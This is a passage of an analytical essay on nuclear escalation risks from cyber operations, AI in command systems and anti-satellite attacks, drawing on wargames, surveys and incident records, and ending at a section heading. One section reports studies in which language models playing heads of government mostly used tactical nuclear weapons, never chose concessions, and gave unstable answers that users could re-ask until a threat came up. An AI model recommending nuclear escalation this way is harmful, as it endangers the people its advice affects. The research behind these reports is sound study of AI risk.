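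The game also left out the most dangerous case in Gartzke and Lindsay's theory. Every team with a vulnerability knew about it, so no victim mistakenly believed that its deterrent was intact. Each team also made only one plan per scenario, with no live opponent to react to it. This made the games easy to compare but ruled out any spiral of misread moves. A test of the theory would need two teams, one with a secret exploit and the other with false confidence in its deterrent, to play several rounds against each other.

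### Surveys find a firebreak, up to a point

A government that uses a cyber weapon because it seems mild is assuming that its opponent will see it the same way. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) examined how the public sees such attacks. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, a study of support for retaliation, it found that people are less willing to retaliate against a cyber operation than against a physical attack with the same effects. This suggests a firebreak between cyber attacks and other kinds of attack.

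The reason is unclear. Good Authority, a political science site, suggests that people can't easily imagine a cyber attack that kills thousands, because none has happened. The attacker is also harder to identify than after an air strike, and deaths from a failed power grid or water supply would come days later. A lack of fear is a less likely explanation, since research cited in *Responding to Uncertainty* found similar psychological responses to cyber and conventional terrorism.

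People seem more willing to support military retaliation for a cyber attack if it has killed someone. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel news reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Cyber attacks led to strong support for military strikes only when they were deadly, and anger largely explained the link. An attack that cut a nuclear command system's communications might kill nobody, so on this evidence the public might not demand retaliation. But the public might not hear of the attack for years, and the people who did know would be judging whether a nuclear strike was about to follow.

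A survey can randomly assign hundreds or thousands of people to different versions of an attack, so its comparisons are usually more precise than those of a game with a hundred teams. But the respondents are mostly members of the public, who read a short text alone, with no intelligence officer to tell them that satellites have stopped working. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) instead uses survey experiments with US military cadets to study ways of hiding who is responsible for an attack, including cyber operations. Cadets know more about the military than most voters, but few will ever advise a president on nuclear weapons.

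Games are better than surveys at showing why people choose as they do, because they last for hours and players have to persuade each other. In one team, the others overruled and "impeached" a head of state who wanted to use nuclear weapons, which a survey of individuals would miss. Players also pay more attention. When Schneider and colleagues gave the same scenario to an online game and to a survey, 97.5 per cent of the players answered questions about it correctly, against 73 per cent of the survey respondents. But a game needs more people than a survey to produce the same number of results, because five players who agree on a plan count as a single case. Teams at the same event may also resemble each other. And players face no real consequences, which could make them either more reckless than a real cabinet or more attached to the nuclear taboo than frightened people would be.

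### Where the two methods agree and clash

In both wargames and survey experiments, people treat a cyber attack as a smaller step than a physical one. Wargame players liked the exploit partly for that reason, and survey respondents are slower to retaliate after a cyber attack. These findings are consistent with *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020), which reports that observational studies, surveys and simulations have found little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation.

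The findings conflict on attacks against nuclear command itself. The team that ordered nuclear retaliation for a hack of its command system treated the hack as equivalent to a nuclear attack. The United States took a similar but vaguer position in 2018, when it threatened that attacks on its nuclear command could bring a nuclear response. One team is thin evidence, but it makes sense that attacks on nuclear command would be treated differently from other cyber attacks. A blackout is bad whoever causes it, while the loss of a command system is frightening mainly because of what may come next. The results on power grids and elections probably shouldn't be applied to nuclear command.

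Real cases can't settle the matter yet. Michael Fischerkeller argues in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* that nobody has observed cyber operations in a crisis between nuclear-armed equals, and that the research gives no grounds for confidence about how such a crisis would go. Schneider also says, in the Texas National Security Review podcast *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), that there is very little data on cyber and nuclear weapons together.

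### Could anyone build such a weapon?

If the exploit described on the wargame's cards could not exist, the game would mostly show how players act on wishful thinking. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, stresses how hard it is to get access to a nuclear command system. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that whether such an exploit could exist depends on how the network is structured.

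Suppose that every launch order passes through one centre, so an attacker with a 5 per cent chance of disabling it has the same chance of blocking all launch orders. If any of ten centres could send the order, and the attacker had a 30 per cent chance of disabling each, the chance of disabling all ten would be 0.3¹⁰, or about one in 170,000. This assumes that the centres fail independently, and ten centres may be little better than one if they all run the same faulty software.

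States still build central hubs because they are efficient and keep control in few hands, which is especially important for nuclear weapons. Schneider expects a network with few hubs to be the most tempting target for a deliberate attack if it carries only nuclear traffic, because the attacker can be sure what it is hitting. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, the main worry is inadvertent escalation. Separating nuclear from conventional networks, a common remedy for entanglement, could therefore make a deliberate attack more attractive unless the state also builds more centres and more paths between them.

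Schneider is not very worried about attacks on individual sensors, because modern forces have so many that software can compensate for the loss of one. That seems right for intelligence in general but less convincing for missile warning, because Acton found that the American system has few spares.

Schneider considers operations that corrupt data the most likely and dangerous kind of cyber operation. An attacker could slip false information into a centre that processes reports from many sensors. Once officers find one false report, they may stop trusting all of them while forces are on alert and commanders may already have authority to fire. The 2023 game didn't test this, because its exploit blocked launches and players always knew what was happening around them. Researchers would learn more about accidental war from an experiment in which some of the warning data were false than from another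 game about blocked launches.

By 2026 AI systems had become very good at finding flaws in ordinary software, which could change several assumptions behind this research. Cheaper discovery might give weaker states exploits that only a few intelligence agencies could once afford. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws first, and better monitoring could detect some intrusions that would otherwise go unnoticed. In Gartzke and Lindsay's scheme, that would move some crises out of the most dangerous category. But an attacker who expects to lose access within weeks has more reason to use it early in a crisis, and the wargame players were already eager to use an exploit that might not last. Defenders of nuclear systems may also be slow to install repairs, because they must be sure that a patch won't cause a worse problem.

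None of this is evidence about any nuclear command system. Finding a flaw in a commercial program doesn't provide a way into an isolated military network, where some of the equipment is old or custom-built. AI would matter most where nuclear systems use commercial components, but outsiders don't know how many of these components have flaws or whether anyone could reach them.

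## Simulations and experiments on artificial intelligence in nuclear crises

In a nuclear crisis, AI could find flaws in software, judge whether a missile attack has begun, sort intelligence, suggest options to leaders, guide conventional weapons or, at the extreme, launch missiles without an order. Armed forces have gone much further with some of these uses than with others. Evidence about their effects comes mostly from simulations in which language models play the role of governments, and from experiments on people who receive advice from a machine.

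### What armed forces already use

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* describes a debate centred on three parts of nuclear command: warning, targeting and decision support. Governments say least about warning. Much of the debate concerns what AI might do, but simple automation is old. The Soviet warning system behind the false alarm of 1983 was already partly automated.

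In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. They now judge that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, such as using AI to protect the command system against cyber attack.

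AI has spread fastest in analysis for conventional war. The American Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and picks out possible targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American army corps used it to do with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly brought targets to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Ukraine and Israel use similar systems. Such analysis is hard to separate from advice, since a ranked list of targets is already a recommendation. Scharre and Depp write that the Pentagon also used AI to support planning in Iran.

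India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance and target recognition at Pakistan in May 2025, according to a SIPRI report. An earlier SIPRI paper on escalation describes Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

The Soviet Union came closest to automatic launch with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the system, once switched on, monitored radiation, ground shock and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, so a person still had to act. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs an equivalent.

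Scharre and Depp's reassessment is only partly reassuring, because conventional uses of AI can affect nuclear forces through shared systems. SIPRI's paper on escalation gives the example of an AI-aided cyber attack on a satellite that supports both conventional and nuclear missions.

### Language models as heads of government

Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for later tests. Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases the games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options. The models were more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario, but they could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.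 Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games, 18 against each other and three against copies of themselves. Each model led a nuclear-armed superpower and chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, with both sides moving at the same time. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, which the opponent could not distinguish from a deliberate move.

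In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played a side 14 times, so 7 per cent is a single case. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because the accident rule escalated an action that was already extreme. In one of these games, it mostly showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which the program turned into a full nuclear exchange.

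No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats and strikes worked badly as coercion, since the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

Deadlines made the largest difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. A developer who had tested it only in open-ended games would have considered it safe. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the effect of the deadline can't be fully separated from the effect of the scenario.

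The 95 per cent figure reflects the design of the game as well as the behaviour of the models. The briefing described one of the leaders as unpredictable and risk-tolerant, and in some scenarios players were told that an opportunity might not come again. A model that plays an aggressive leader aggressively is partly following instructions. The game also had a winner and a loser, but deaths among the population did not count against the winner in any obvious way. Payne had no human players for comparison. In Schneider and colleagues' wargame, 9 per cent of human teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, but that game had different rules and only one decision per scenario.

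### The same model with a different question

A much larger test six months later produced almost the opposite result. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country in the leading role and adding or removing a few sentences. Each model answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the options were to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

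Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to these scenarios, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference can't be due only to the choice of models. Some of it is arithmetic. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28 per cent

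over a whole game. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its appearances, so the rest must come from the situation: an opponent who hits back, a losing position or a deadline. A single question about a crisis evidently doesn't predict what a model will recommend after ten rounds of one.

Jensen and colleagues also measured how much the answers depended on details. Averaged over the models, a nuclear threat or nuclear use made up 31 per cent of answers when the acting country was North Korea and 10 per cent when it was the United States. The difference may partly reflect real differences in policy, and some answers for China referred to its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear threats or use for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.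 In another study that Jensen and colleagues cite, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

Repeating the same escalation question often produced different answers. The five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. If a model recommended a nuclear threat one time in five, a staff officer who asked five times would have a 67 per cent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. Somebody who already wanted to make a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one.

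For anyone thinking of buying such a system, this instability is a more useful finding than the rates of nuclear use, because those rates will change with the next version of each model and neither study shows how a real staff would use the answers. Payne suggests that models could help researchers explore crises if someone first calibrates them against human behaviour. Currently, the results depend so much on the set-up that it would be hard to say which set-up had been calibrated.

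### People who receive a machine's advice

A model's recommendation affects a crisis only if someone acts on it. People can trust a machine too little (algorithm aversion) or too much (automation bias), and both errors have contributed to deaths. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly but the crew rejected its output. In 2003, errors in the automatic identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

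Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested trust in AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished testing and training.

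People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak in the middle group to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but think they know more. The pattern resembles the swing between scepticism and faith that Trinkunas and Lin took from Horowitz's 2026 essay.

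The explanation is plausible, but the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the curve is better evidence of who defers to a machine than of who defers too much. Respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample of similar age and education. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials in which the advice was wrong, and after adjustment for differences such as practice scores, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that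 the AI had been extensively tested.

Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as a sign that aversion is more common than over-trust. That figure is probably inflated, because the cadets' trials seem to include rounds in which their first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of easy rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or 524).

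The lower rate of over-trust among cadets is encouraging, and training may explain it. But the cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when more people had used AI. The task also differs greatly from a nuclear decision, because a cadet could check the machine's answer against a picture, while a president who hears that software has detected 200 missiles has nothing comparable to look at.

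### Threats that a computer would carry out

Most writers treat automatic launch as a way to guarantee retaliation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that a government could also use it to make aggressive threats believable. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Handing the launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat believable in the same way.

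Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. All respondents first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of the explicit threat, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Members of the public read one version, and members of Parliament read both.

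| Effect of automation, compared with an explicit threat under Putin's control | 800 members of the public | 117 members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO defied it | 12.3 points higher | 0.6 points higher (not significant) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Support about 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher (not significant) |

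A second public survey, of about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

Oddly, automation made politicians less willing to risk nuclear use, even though it didn't make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when dealing with an unfamiliar machine that nobody could bargain with, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The result could also be due to chance. The difference was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale, with a p-value of about 0.04, which is modest evidence given that the study measured several outcomes.

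Whether the threat was explicit mattered more than whether it was automatic. In the first public sample, the share who thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it was 35 per cent after the vague warning and 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. But explicit threats also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so a government that made them might win the crisis but face a stronger opponent afterwards.

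A real government would find it harder to make such a system credible. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, Russia would have to prove both that it was on and that nobody could quietly switch it off. Revealing how the software worked might convince NATO, but it could also help NATO's hackers disable it, much as revealing a cyber weapon lets the victim repair the flaw it exploits.

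The threat also depends on sensors that NATO might attack for other reasons. In the reversed version of the Baltic scenario, where Russia loses its warning satellites, the programmers of an automatic system would have had to decide years earlier whether it should treat a loss of data as an attack. If it does, a conventional operation could start a nuclear war with no Russian leader involved. If it ignores the loss, NATO has a new reason to blind the satellites early.

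### Better warning and its limits

AI can process data from many sensors faster than people can, so leaders who may have less than ten minutes to decide might learn of an attack sooner and have longer to think. It could also raise fewer false alarms, miss fewer real attacks and, in peacetime, search a country's own command system for weaknesses. But SIPRI's escalation paper points out that AI in conventional forces adds time pressure by encouraging everyone to react faster. Faster analysis will not give leaders longer to think if the military uses the time saved to prepare a strike.

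Invented figures can illustrate how much AI might improve nuclear warning. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks but raises a serious false alarm once in 10,000 days. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is about 1 per cent. If AI reduces false alarms to one in 100,000 days, that chance rises to only about 9 per cent. In a crisis, when the daily chance of an attack might be one in 1,000, about 91 per cent of the original system's alarms would be real, compared with 99 per cent of the improved system's. The improved system would raise fewer false alarms, but officers would have more reason to believe those that remained.

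Nobody could check such a system against real events. To be 95 per cent sure that it raises a false alarm no more than once in 10,000 days, its operators would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Engineers can run simulated attacks much faster, but the result is only as reliable as the simulation. SIPRI describes the shortage of data from past nuclear crises as a common concern among states and experts. The Soviet Union had a related problem in the early 1980s with VRYAN, a program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its operators fed it selective data that confirmed their fears, and this bias contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

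Deliberate deception is even harder to test for. An attacker could corrupt the data that a system learns from or the data it receives in a crisis. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, worries about third parties who want two nuclear powers to fight. In 2016 a false news report said that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Johnson expects AI to make such deception easier and more convincing. The 2016 incident is weak evidence of danger, since Israel's defence ministry denied the report and the exchange went no further. A forged report would be harder to correct during a war in which warning satellites were already out of action.

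AI therefore looks most useful where people have time to find its mistakes, as in a peacetime search for software flaws. It could also help as an extra check on an alarm, as long as officers are still required to complete the other checks when the AI agrees with the alarm.

### Why a human decision does not settle the matter

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. These pledges are worth having because they reject the kind of automatic threat that Schwartz and Horowitz tested. But SIPRI finds no agreement on what human control means. It could mean that a machine can't act until a person approves, or only that a person can stop it. States have also not defined which steps before the final order need human control.

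Those earlier steps may decide the outcome. Suppose that in the Baltic scenario a program combines data from the satellites and radars that still work and reports an 85 per cent chance that a nuclear attack has begun. Officers use that estimate to draw up options, and the president chooses one. A human has made the decision, as the pledges require, but the estimate came from a program that had no real examples of a blinding attack to learn from, and the president had only a few minutes and no other picture of what was happening.

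Adding more people gives less protection against a false report when they all rely on the same program. If each of five advisers independently had an 8 per cent chance of accepting a false report, roughly the rate among the cadets, the chance of all five accepting it would be about three in a million. But if all five read the same summary from one program, they are likely to make the same mistake, and the chance could be close to 8 per cent. The American rule that infrared satellites and radars should both confirm an attack could fail for the same reason. If one program interprets the data from both, a single fault could make both appear to show missiles.

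A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors by over-trusting a system that is consistently accurate than one whose accuracy varies. Officers would therefore be least prepared to doubt a warning program with a perfect record over twenty years.

AI could also influence a decision by leaving out options. It is harder for a president to choose a compromise that nobody mentioned than to reject a nuclear threat that a model suggested. Jensen and colleagues saw a small example of this when they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions. On arms control, where the only choices had been to cooperate or not, models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperation with conditions each time.

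A second team that worked from the raw sensor data without seeing the program's answer could restore some of the lost independence. The team would need several minutes to reach a judgement, which might use up all the time the software had saved.

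## The observed record of space weapons, satellite attacks and false alarms

In November 1979 a computer at NORAD began warning of a Soviet nuclear attack. Officers checked the raw data from the warning satellites, contacted the radar sites and found no sign of missiles. A technician had put a training tape into the computer that ran the live warning system. *Mapping Cyber-related Missile and Satellite Incidents and Confidence-Building Measures* (Saalman, Saveleva Dovgal and Su, 2023) lists this false alarm among 14 incidents between 1962 and 2023 in which computers reportedly played a part. Unlike simulations, such incidents show how real officers and governments behaved, but they are few and governments have published only some of the details.

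### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

During the 1979 false alarm, control centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters took off before officers cancelled the alert. The Pentagon later built a separate training site so that nobody could feed an exercise into the live system again.

Three more alarms, in May and June 1980, came partly from a faulty circuit. NORAD's computers regularly sent other command posts a message giving the number of missiles launched, normally 000. The fault changed some of the zeros to twos, so the posts received reports of two submarine-launched missiles on their way, and then of 200. The numbers were so random that officers reviewed the data, and they found no missiles.

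In September 1983 the Soviet warning satellite system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a small number of intercontinental missiles. Sunlight glinting at an unlucky angle probably caused the false alarm. Some officers doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, waited for ground radars to confirm the attack, but they never did. The Soviet Union later put warning satellites into geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where they could view the American missile fields from another angle.

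Each time, the officers could check the alarm against data that the fault had not affected, but in a war that data could be unavailable. In the Baltic scenario, an American officer who receives a false alarm can't check it against data from satellites that Russia has disabled, and clear radar screens are less reassuring if the enemy has gliders. The Soviet officers also assumed that a real attack would be huge. An officer who expected a limited strike, as Acton does, would have had less reason to doubt the 1983 alarm.

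On the public record, none of these alarms led to a leader deciding whether to launch. Good procedure was part of the reason, but officers also began with a strong and correct belief that an attack was unlikely, because the superpowers were not fighting each other. The alarms are therefore good evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes in peacetime, but much weaker evidence that officers could do so just after losing some of their satellites to an enemy.

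A later fault shows how easily an accident could look like an attack. In October 2010 the US Air Force lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes because five computers had fallen out of step. According to Saalman and colleagues, nobody could have launched the missiles in that time, even from the airborne back-up system. Technicians restarted the computers. Had this happened during a war with Russia, officers would have had to consider whether someone had hacked them.

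### What SIPRI's list contains

Six of the 14 incidents were human errors or malfunctions, and all six involved missile warnings or the missiles themselves. In some of them, officers misread a fault. The other eight incidents were deliberate and involved satellites, their operators or other infrastructure. Hackers disrupted satellites in some of these cases, but none was a known attack on a nuclear warning system, so the list includes no known case of such an attack causing a false alarm.

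Seven of the eight deliberate cases date from 2018 or later, which Saalman and colleagues interpret as a trend towards intentional targeting. The trend is probably real, but its size is uncertain because many of the cases come from the war in Ukraine, which journalists and security companies have watched closely, and because some hackers advertised what they had done. The list covers only incidents with a computer element, so it leaves out the Norwegian research rocket that set off a Russian alert in 1995.

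Two of the incidents were false alarms that reached the public. In January 2018, a mistake during a drill sent people in Hawaii a text message warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Officials took 38 minutes to withdraw it, longer than an ICBM needs to travel between continents. In February 2023, hackers reportedly broke into a satellite operator's infrastructure and made radio stations in parts of Moscow and 11 other Russian cities broadcast warnings to shelter from a missile strike. Neither alarm led to a known military response. This is slight evidence against Hersman's worry that disinformation could start a nuclear crisis, although the officers watching the sensors had no reason to believe either message.

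### Ways to disable a satellite

An attacker can target a satellite, the ground equipment that controls it, or the radio links between them. The methods differ in how easily the victim can trace them, how long the damage lasts and who else is harmed.

| Method | Can the victim trace it? | Can the damage be undone? | Who else suffers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile or deliberate collision | Usually, especially after a missile launch | No | Owners of satellites at similar heights, because of debris |
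| Nuclear explosion in orbit | The explosion is obvious, but its author might deny it | No | Nearly everyone with satellites in low orbit |
| Laser | Often with difficulty | Dazzling ends with the beam, but a strong beam can ruin a sensor | Usually nobody |
| Jamming | Receivers can help locate the transmitter | Yes, by switching it off | Other users of the signal nearby |
| Cyber attack on ground equipment | Often only after weeks or months | Sometimes, by repairing or replacing equipment | Other customers of the same network |

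A missile needs no explosive, because at 8 km/s each kilogram carries about 32 million joules, nearly eight times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. A laser beam that spreads at a constant angle is about 5,000 times weaker at 36,000 km, the height of many warning satellites, than at 500 km, so lasers on the ground mainly threaten satellites in low orbit. A laser in orbit could get much closer to its target. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) expects that China could put directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, into orbit by the late 2020s, according to *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026).

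Military planners like reversible methods, such as jamming and hacking, because they seem less provocative. But an officer who has just lost a satellite's signal doesn't know whether the satellite will recover, or whether an enemy, a solar storm or a software fault caused the failure. In the first hour, these methods may therefore cause more confusion than a missile would, even if they cause less damage.

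### Tests that hit a state's own satellites

The height of the target strongly affects how long debris from a destructive test stays in orbit. In January 2007 China fired a missile at one of its old weather satellites, about 860 km up. The collision produced more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, many of which will stay in orbit for decades. In March 2019 India hit a much lower target, about 300 km up, where thin air drags debris down. That test produced a few hundred trackable pieces, nearly all of which burned up within about two years. Russia's target in November 2021 was about 480 km up and broke into more than 1,500 trackable pieces. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their capsules.

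All three governments targeted their own satellites, so the tests don't show how a victim would respond. They do show that a state can't confine the effects of such an attack to its target, or even to other countries. Raju (2025), in *Parameters to Assess Escalation Risks in Space*, notes that no state has ever used a physical weapon against another state's satellite. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) found no test or use of anti-satellite missiles in the year to spring 2025, in an assessment reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025).

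Activity has meanwhile shifted to satellites that can approach other satellites. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists probable Russian prototypes of orbital anti-satellite weapons launched in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025. The last four went into orbits that matched those of American national-security satellites. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it had weapons in orbit too. Meduza's *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed a space* (2026) quotes the air force secretary, Troy Meink, as saying the weapons can defend American forces against "hostile adversary action". Scripps News' *US acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026) reports that officials did not explain what the weapons were or how they worked. A Chinese analyst quoted by Deng compared Washington's complaints about Chinese and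 Russian weapons to a thief shouting "stop thief".

A satellite that moves close to another may be inspecting it, eavesdropping on it or preparing to attack it. Wan (2026) points out in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* that there is little or no precedent for unannounced manoeuvres near a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear missions. The two governments involved could disagree about how serious the approach was, and so could ministries within one government.

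### The attack on Viasat

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe stopped working. They belonged to customers of KA-SAT, a communications satellite owned by the American company Viasat. The attackers entered the network on the ground, through a badly configured remote-access device, and did not touch the satellite itself. They reached the part of the network that managed customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory, so that the modems could no longer connect. Security researchers later identified the program that overwrote the data and named it AcidRain.

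The attack was probably aimed at the Ukrainian military, which used the network. It disconnected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands in other countries. According to Saalman and colleagues, it affected about 3,000 wind turbines in Germany. The turbines could keep turning, but their operators lost remote contact with them. The damage was limited to one consumer section of the network, which a subsidiary of another company ran for Viasat.

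The Viasat attack is the clearest recorded case of spillover. It disrupted infrastructure in a NATO country at the start of a regional war, yet no government treated it as a reason to fight Russia. This fits survey findings of a firebreak between cyber and physical attacks. Public attribution can also be slow. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days after the attack. Their intelligence services may have known much earlier, but a president deciding whether to launch on warning would have only minutes.

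Raju proposes judging how escalatory an attack in space is by its target, the capability used, its effect and its consequences. The Viasat attack scores low on nearly all four criteria. The target was a commercial internet service, the weapon was software, customers could get new modems, and no deaths were reported. Blinding a missile-warning satellite would score high on target and consequences, even if the attacker used the same kind of software and the satellite recovered the next day. The mild reaction to the Viasat attack is therefore a poor guide to how Washington would react to losing its warning satellites, and the theory of misinterpreted warning concerns only the loss of warning satellites.

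In June 2023, hackers disrupted Dozor-Teleport, a Russian satellite company whose customers include military units and the Federal Security Service. At least two groups claimed responsibility. One presented itself as part of the Wagner mercenary company, but some Russian experts suspected that someone was posing as Wagner. Russia didn't visibly retaliate. A government has good reason to wait when it can't tell whether an attack is foreign or part of a domestic mutiny, but waiting would be harder if the lost link carried nuclear orders.

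### Jammed navigation

Jamming is the most common attack on satellite services because it is easy. The satellites of the American Global Positioning System (GPS) orbit about 20,200 km up. A transmitter 100 km from a receiver is about 200 times closer, so each watt it sends arrives about 40,000 times stronger. Receivers can filter out some of the noise, but a low-power transmitter can still drown out the signal. Spoofing, a more elaborate technique, sends a false signal that makes the receiver calculate the wrong position.

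Much of the spillover occurs because aircraft fly high. The curve of the Earth shields a car from a distant jammer on the ground, but an airliner 10 km up can receive the jammer's signal from about 360 km away. In 2024 jamming closed some civilian air routes to Estonia that required GPS. Raju reports similar effects, which experts attribute to Russia, in Finland, Norway, Poland and Sweden. Kratos, an American supplier of satellite ground systems, describes continuing interference with navigation and satellite communications as a long-term effect of the war.

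Years of jamming without a military response suggest that governments tolerate it, at least while nobody dies. Jamming also has only a weak connection to nuclear weapons. GPS satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions, but a jammer near the Baltic interferes with receivers on the ground and in aircraft and does not affect those sensors. Routine jamming could even be dangerous because officers who are used to it may not notice when it is preparation for an attack, or may overreact when it suddenly gets worse.

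### Cosmos 2553 and the reported nuclear satellite

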